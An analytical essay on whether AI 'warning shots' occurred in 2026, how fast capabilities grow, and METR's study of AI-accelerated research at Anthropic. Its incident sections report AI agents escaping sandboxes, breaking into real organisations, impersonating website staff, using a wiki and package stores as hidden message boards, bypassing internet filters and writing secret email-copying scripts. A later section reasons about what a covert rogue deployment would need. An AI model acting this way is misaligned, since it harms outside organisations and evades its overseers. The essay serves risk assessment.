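The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, doubts that any such definition can settle whether an event was a warning shot. He argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If the event had caused a disaster, people would call it a disaster, so in a warning shot nothing very bad has happened yet. Anyone who isn't worried can therefore describe the same event as a minor bug that engineers will soon fix. This makes it circular to promise to take the risk seriously once there is a warning shot, because people will only call an event a warning shot if it has already convinced them.

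He also expects early failures to look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill you. Adults laugh at the child because children almost always grow up into decent people. People don't have the same reason to expect AI systems to turn out well, but they laugh at the failures anyway, then get used to them. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators repeatedly find earlier failures that people ignored because they had caused no harm.

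His case was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine Bing in 2023. It threatened to kill users or report them to the police, though it could do neither. Microsoft patched it, and people made songs and memes about it.

The July attack counts partly against him. Few people found it endearing, and a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build tools for slowing automated AI development. But people did draw incompatible conclusions from it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats it as a warning to people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout concludes mainly that even controlled environments contain unintended routes to sensitive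 systems. Forescout sells security, but that reading is fair. Someone who holds it can accept every fact in the investigators' account without worrying more about takeover.

Gwern is right about the third condition, but the circularity disappears if people name in advance the observation that would change their minds, as the researcher with the data centre did. It also matters who presents the event. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that people took the summer's incidents seriously partly because the AI companies themselves emphasised them, whereas in April Anthropic had put an escape by its Mythos model deep inside a 244-page document. If that is right, the companies have considerable control over which incidents become warnings.

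### Incidents from before 28 August

Some of these events became public only in the autumn. They add to what people know about the risk, but they had already happened when Cotra wrote, so none of them can be the further warning she doubted would come.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and on 30 July reported three in which its models had broken into real organisations. It blamed an outside testing company's misconfiguration, which had left internet access open. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records; Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed; and an internal research model got into unrelated accounts and then backed off. By September Anthropic had added a fourth case, in which an early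 version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information. Where the models had been told they were in a simulation, the harm was real but is weaker evidence that they would knowingly break the rules.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. One was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Two days later, Meta disclosed its own hacking case.

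On 4 September, after Cotra's post, independent researchers showed that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, using it as a message board to share answers and ways out of their sandboxes. A week later OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, two months before the Hugging Face attack, and said they had done only "benign tasks" there.

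80,000 Hours also lists an attack on an Australian government healthcare site but gives no date, so it cannot safely count as a new incident. It may be one of the intrusions in California's lawsuit of 16 November. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

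California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* points out, and without dates or descriptions, it is unclear how many of the incidents were serious.

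### Incidents since 28 August

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent did no reported damage, but OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026). The pause suggests that OpenAI was concerned about more than a faulty filter.

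The most detailed new case began on 20 October. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had told agents to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that do not exist, and never to give up. The company says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. About 40 of them looked for administrator passwords on the website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark. Epoch's staff noticed and opened a message line for the agents. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours, some of them posing as Epoch employees.

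Trajectory Labs then gave the agents a local copy of the site to work on. Some found the real server's address and went back to it. When the company blocked direct connections, one agent reached the site through an outside service that reads web pages. The agents also used a store of software packages as a shared message board, as the July agents had. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November.

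Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs says it never asked for break-ins or impersonation, but admits that it should have got Epoch's permission first. It also ordered the agents never to stop, which partly explains their persistence. Even so, the case weakens OpenAI's defence that the July incident came from an unusual combination of circumstances, because a different company's model behaved in much the same way, on a smaller scale, when given another impossible task.

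Two other reports provide weaker evidence. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context (the text it was working from) and never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. In October the AI company Cohere claimed that another developer's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

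The table applies the first three conditions. It leaves out the fourth because people apparently still had time to act in every case, though nobody can be certain.

| Incident | Serious and unwanted? | Did people find out? | Taken as evidence of takeover risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 28 August** | | | |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Unwanted but harmless | Yes, at once | Hardly; most people laughed |
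| July attack | Yes | Yes, after several days | Yes by many, but others saw a security failure |
| Anthropic's breached organisations | Yes, though a faulty test setup shares the blame | Yes, when Anthropic searched old runs | A little, mostly as support for July |
| UK institute's tests | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Meta's case | Probably; few details | Yes | A little |
| German wiki and RubyGems | Unwanted; harm unclear | Yes, months later | A little |
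| Australian healthcare site (undated) | Probably | Yes | Mainly as a failure of safeguards |
| **After 28 August** | | | |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Unwanted but minor | Yes, within days | Partly, judging by OpenAI's pause |
| Gemini agents at Epoch AI | Yes, though the instructions encouraged it | Yes, as it happened | Little; the remedy was better isolation |
| OpenAI's email scripts | Unwanted, but never run | Yes, within weeks | Little |
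| Qwen3.8 in Cohere's test | Unclear | Yes, if Cohere is right | Little |

### Whether another one has come

Under the four conditions, the September training run is the best candidate, though a weak one. Its developer took it very seriously, but one agent consulting a chatbot is hardly a serious incident. In the Gemini case, the agents' conduct was more alarming, but the response was mostly limited to engineering. A lenient reader could say that another small warning shot has come. That would answer the doubt in Cotra's original sentence, which was only about whether there would be "another".

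It does not answer her revised doubt about "such a clear" warning. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes her calling the July attack "far more severe than previous publicly documented misalignment incidents", and nothing since has been nearly as severe. The Gemini agents failed to get in, and there were only about 40 of them, compared with about 1,200 agents on the July message board.

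Under Gao's definition, no warning shot has come since July, and the 2024 test and what happened in July probably weren't warning shots either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and a YouGov poll that month found half of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. But one bill falls far short of showing support from half of all policymakers, and a worried voter does not necessarily want AI development to stop.

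On Gwern's view, the question has no single answer, because people who were already worried can count several new warnings since August, while others can count none. But his argument suggests that each new incident is less likely than the last to meet the third condition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, more than at the previous peak in March. Someone who has already heard of a dozen breakouts may not be alarmed by the next, even if it is worse. This would be another reason for Cotra's doubt, though not one she gave, and it would apply even if agents never learned to hide. California's lawsuit shows that some officials were still paying attention in November, but the state sued over unfair competition and public nuisance, and it is asking the court for safer practices and money.

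## How much AI capabilities change in six months

AI had already been improving quickly for years before Cotra's post, so judging her forecast of extremely rapid advances requires knowing how much AI ordinarily improves in six months. The two main measures of the pace are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks.

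### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, the longest of which took 16 hours. Models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR can fit a curve to the results. One way to write it is:

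p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a much shorter 80% horizon for each model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours. With those two values, b equals 1, and the curve predicts 95% success only on tasks of up to 50 minutes and 99% success only on tasks of up to 10 minutes. Both predictions extrapolate the curve a long way and may be badly off, but they show how much the horizon depends on the required success rate.

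The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. A program scores every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Few tasks have a penalty for mistakes, and none involves other autonomous agents. The last difference matters here because the July agents did their most surprising work together. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace office workers or threaten humanity. That goes too far, since a model that can finish two days of programming is plainly more capable than one that can manage five minutes, but the chart does measure progress in only one kind of work.

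*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the chart this autumn, allowing for errors in the times humans took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the chart is better evidence about the speed of progress than about what models can do today. The estimated speed could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short.

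Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the chart's earlier growth required little improvement in capability. Outside that range, Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption, so the finding gives little reason to doubt the growth of the past year.

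### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on an old one. Epoch therefore compares models that have taken the same tests. Suppose an old model scores 60% on an easy test, a newer one scores 95% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and the newest takes only the hard test and scores 70%. The middle model's scores link the two tests, so Epoch can put all three models on one scale.

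Epoch AI points out that an ECI value is an abstract number, and has a page that converts it into expected scores on each benchmark. On some benchmarks the conversion curve is steep, so a few extra ECI points take a model from failing most of the test to passing most of it. A steady rise in the ECI can therefore come with a sudden change in a particular skill.

The index is also better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. Nobody has shown that going from 150 to 160 adds as much ability in practice as going from 160 to 170. Epoch also recently changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-founded margins of error, but the change makes comparisons between old and new scores slightly less reliable.

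### Six months at the published rates

Cotra's six months come to 184 days. Something that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(184/d) in that time.

The choice of d matters a good deal. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before its latest revision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress on hacking tasks in a similar way. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

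Epoch has estimated that the ECI has risen about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch's newer estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

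| Trend | Whose figure | Rate | Change in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, since 2024 | METR | Doubles every 89 days | 2^(184/89) = 4.2 times |
| Time horizon, as the press gives it | Newsroom America | Doubles every 4 months | 2^(6/4) = 2.8 times |
| Time horizon, since 2019 | METR | Doubles every 196 days | 2^(184/196) = 1.9 times |
| Hacking tasks, newer estimate | AISI | Doubles every 4.7 months | 2^(6/4.7) = 2.4 times |
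| Hacking tasks, older estimate | AISI | Doubles every 8 months | 2^(6/8) = 1.7 times |
| ECI, older estimate | Epoch AI | 15 points a year | 15 / 2 = 7.5 points |
| ECI, newer estimate | Epoch AI | 14 points a year | 14 / 2 = 7 points |
| OpenAI's version of the ECI | OpenAI | 16.4 points a year | 16.4 / 2 = 8.2 points |

Suppose that the best agents in August could succeed at 16-hour tasks (two working days) half the time. By the end of February, they would succeed equally often at tasks of about 31 hours (four working days) at the slowest of METR's rates and 67 hours (eight working days) at the fastest. Reaching tasks of about 160 hours, a month of skilled work, would take roughly 10 months from August at the fastest rate, 13 at the middle one and 21 at the slowest.

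The two measures agree fairly well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 7.5 points correspond to one and a half doublings, or a 2.8-fold increase, which is what a four-month doubling time gives over six months. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the rule came from models that appear on both scales.

### March to August 2026

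The six months before Cotra's post should be the best guide to what she meant, but METR's chart is barely usable for that period. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement extremely noisy. Claude Mythos Preview followed with "at least 16 hours" and a range from 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so we can't tell from the chart whether Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

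The task suite has too few long tasks for the chart to support either those who say that Mythos Preview broke the trend or those who say that it stayed on the trend. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

Even so, progress early in the year beat expectations inside METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR staff member in March, explains why forecasts made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative. When those forecasts were made, the longest time horizon was about 5 hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 achieved about half of that increase almost immediately, if the 12-hour estimate can be trusted.

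Hacking tests show the change more clearly. AISI has built simulated company networks in which a model starts with a foothold and has to complete an attack. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In test results that AISI published in May, Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

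Both models did substantially better than either of AISI's doubling rates had predicted, though AISI thought it unclear whether this marked a new trend. Two models are a small sample, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one. In the July attack, agents got administrator-level access at a real company, which partly resolves the second doubt. This happened about three months after the first complete attack in a simulation.

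### September to November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the post, and it scored far higher than March's best model on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that included features OpenAI designed to help the model manage long sessions. Only the first score allows a fair comparison with other models, but the difference between the two shows that a company can make its agents more capable between releases by changing the software around the model.

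Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, and later solved the one problem in the set that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When the test launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on a slightly different set of problems.

These results support Cotra's forecast less than their dates suggest. OpenAI must have built Astra before 28 August, so its scores mostly reflect what one company already had when the six months began. Scores on both tests are also close to the maximum, so they will change little by February even if the models improve a lot.

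Later releases are better evidence. Epoch gave Astra an ECI of 167 in September. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe as above the pre-Astra trend in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. That score is seven points higher than Astra's ten weeks earlier, about as much as the index usually gains in six months.

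The evidence does not show that progress has tripled, since the change in Epoch's method may account for some of the difference and records tend to come in jumps. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could suggest one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the companies' unreleased models rule this out, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found roughly doubled progress there. Public evidence alone does not settle the question. If no model scores above 174 on the ECI before the end of February, the six months will have been ordinary by that measure.

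Cotra's argument may require only an ordinary six months of progress, though, because it relies on another jump like the last one, not on a faster pace.

Results on narrower tests can change a lot while the index rises at its usual rate. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. They also report that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, now scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months ago. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, another model with open weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI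 Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the same browser.

METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

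### Benchmarks and real work

Naam makes the most detailed case that the charts exaggerate. He uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how often agents succeed at the tasks employees give them. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents can do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Extrapolating METR's chart with the ECI gives results 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

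Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. METR times skilled people who are new to the particular code, and somebody who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied to OpenAI, the remaining gap would be a factor of about 3.3, or roughly seven months of progress at a doubling time of four months. This correction to the charts matters, but it would postpone the danger by less than a year.

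Naam replies that the 80% horizon at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. OpenAI's presentation of its data gives the opposite impression. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

Both impressions can be correct. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to the usual estimates. The 80% horizon from the same curves barely changed, going from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only two data points for each month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths used, although the October value happens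 to match Naam's. It suggests that agents are getting much better at occasionally finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

The data have other weaknesses. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given models different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the improvement. Results also differ widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

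Epoch's attempt to replace its own employees with AI supports the same conclusion as Naam's figures. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic pieces of its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart summarise the result as "not yet". Zvi similarly writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted and tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly.

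### The skills that a takeover would need

The public measures cover some of the skills needed for a takeover much better than others. Hacking has the best tests, and it is improving about as fast as any skill researchers measure. METR's original tasks did not test cooperation between agents. OpenAI trained the main July model in teamwork, which could have made a large difference to what the agents achieved together while barely changing the model's score on any test it took alone.

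A seven-point rise in the ECI doesn't show which of these skills improved. It could come from better mathematics, with no change in a model's ability to deceive a security team. A model could also get much better at deceiving people while its score on 41 benchmarks stayed about the same.

In a takeover, AI agents would need less reliability to break into a network than to stay hidden. A group breaking in needs only one success, so a 50% success rate can be enough, although Marcus is right in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this is a low bar for most jobs. If each of ten agents has an independent 50% chance, all ten will fail about once in a thousand tries. When agents are hiding, a single failure may expose them all. If each of 100 agents has a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses,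 so neither result is exact. The fast-growing 50% horizon is nevertheless more relevant to breaking in, and the slow-growing 80% horizon is closer to what a long deception would need.

This counts against Cotra's forecast that agents will probably be able to run a covert rogue deployment by the end of February. The agents would have to stay hidden without an automatic scorer to show whether they were succeeding, and METR found models weakest at work that requires judgement. But agents inside an AI company would be doing some of the work they are best at. OpenAI's agents already succeed four times out of five at monitoring training runs, which would help rogue agents learn what the staff can see.

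Physical power remains the least advanced. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is real progress, but people built those lines, still maintain them and can switch them off.

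## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and test ideas for the next model. If this help is large and grows with every model, past rates of progress are a poor guide to the six months after Cotra's post. Such help could even lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so effectively that capabilities rise much faster than before.

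The best evidence on whether AI has started speeding up its own development is METR's study of Anthropic, which came out on 5 November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the study a much bigger update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack. She did not work on the study and has not seen the unredacted version.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used in training), headcounts, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to METR, as quoted by Zvi, two Anthropic researchers collected data, did analysis and commented on the work throughout. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive, and METR did not have free access to the unreleased models (Lorica,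 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The study therefore depends heavily on numbers that Anthropic supplied.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI benchmark index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

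Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical one because it also accounts for doubts about what the index measures.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, estimates the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15 points a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the whole industry. At the new rate, six months would bring 14 or 15 points instead of seven or eight.

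Unreleased models contribute a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

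These scores are some of the most recent published evidence, but outsiders cannot check them. Some of the points on the chart may also not be independent of each other. Dprkay noticed that two unreleased entries share dates with public models and suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying model.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace rather than 2 times.

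METR's public case for this is mostly a process of elimination. Anthropic trains with more compute every year, but METR had the figures and is confident that training compute did not begin to grow faster. Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but not an acceleration. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, METR reasoned that a hiring spree, a large new supply of data or a research breakthrough may have set off the acceleration, but that none of them can explain why it has lasted a year. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

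The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But a single better training method could have both raised the models' test scores and made them better programmers, even if Claude's help did nothing to speed up development.

METR could not make the comparison that would settle the matter, between Anthropic and the same company working without Claude. Ruling out other causes does not prove that AI was responsible, because there may be causes that nobody considered. METR's published statement also covers only compute for training. Researchers need compute for small experiments too, and giving them more would speed up their work without any help from AI. METR may have addressed this in the text Anthropic removed, since Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

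Reports from Anthropic's staff are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, if coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project still takes 54% of its former time, so it goes less than twice as fast.

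METR had reasons to distrust such estimates before it went to Anthropic. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Counting code is a little more objective. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was producing eight times as much code per engineer per day as before, and said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's total output. Output more than doubled in every economic model he tried, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with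 him, and AI-written code can be wordy.

### How solid the doubling is

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable excuse, but readers still have to trust METR. The redacted evidence allowed several interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

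The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic might have become twice as good at improving performance on those tasks without making the same progress on work that calls for judgement. But the index could also understate progress. METR points out that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

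A slow baseline would also inflate the result. METR concedes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, a rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast as normal.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most pointed criticism of the public data. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds an acceleration of about 1.4 times. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because compute can grow at its usual average rate but in uneven steps. A large step in the middle of a one-year period makes the trend for the whole year look steep.

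Benjamin Todd had raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when Mythos appeared. He also suggested that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging behind its rivals. The newer models make a fluke less likely. Catching up is still a possible explanation, because Lorica reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models to the analysis. METR replies that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

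| How the acceleration is measured | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AECI with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR |
| Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| A one-off jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times | dprkay |
| Ord's allowance for the larger training run | About 1.4 times | Rodriguez |
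| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |

Depending on the statistical method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, though most versions give a value near 2. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected a check against public data to undermine METR's result, but the check convinced him. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR's conclusion never rested mainly on the AECI, which was just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left visible.

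Shlegeris is right about that, but his answer relies on evidence readers can't see. The public data support an acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times. Preferring the upper end requires trusting METR, and its record is a fair reason to do so. The group took no payment, and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic has a stake in the exact figure because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, sets a threshold at 2. Anthropic reaches that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company publicly reported a factor below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public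 report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in the latest filing for its stock-market launch, that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects of its next models. The admission is useful but adds little independent evidence, because Anthropic and METR drew on the same data.

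### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI development, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold.

Capabilities depend on training compute and on software, which here means the algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same compute. Compute grows at its old rate, so software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let a be the overall acceleration and f the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software must then improve faster by a factor of

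x = 1 + (a − 1) / f

With a = 2, x is 3 if software used to supply half of the progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so if compute is fixed, research output rises with the square root of labour. For software to improve two to three times as fast with the same compute, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. She raises the figure to perhaps 10 because a year of rapid progress has used up the easier ideas.

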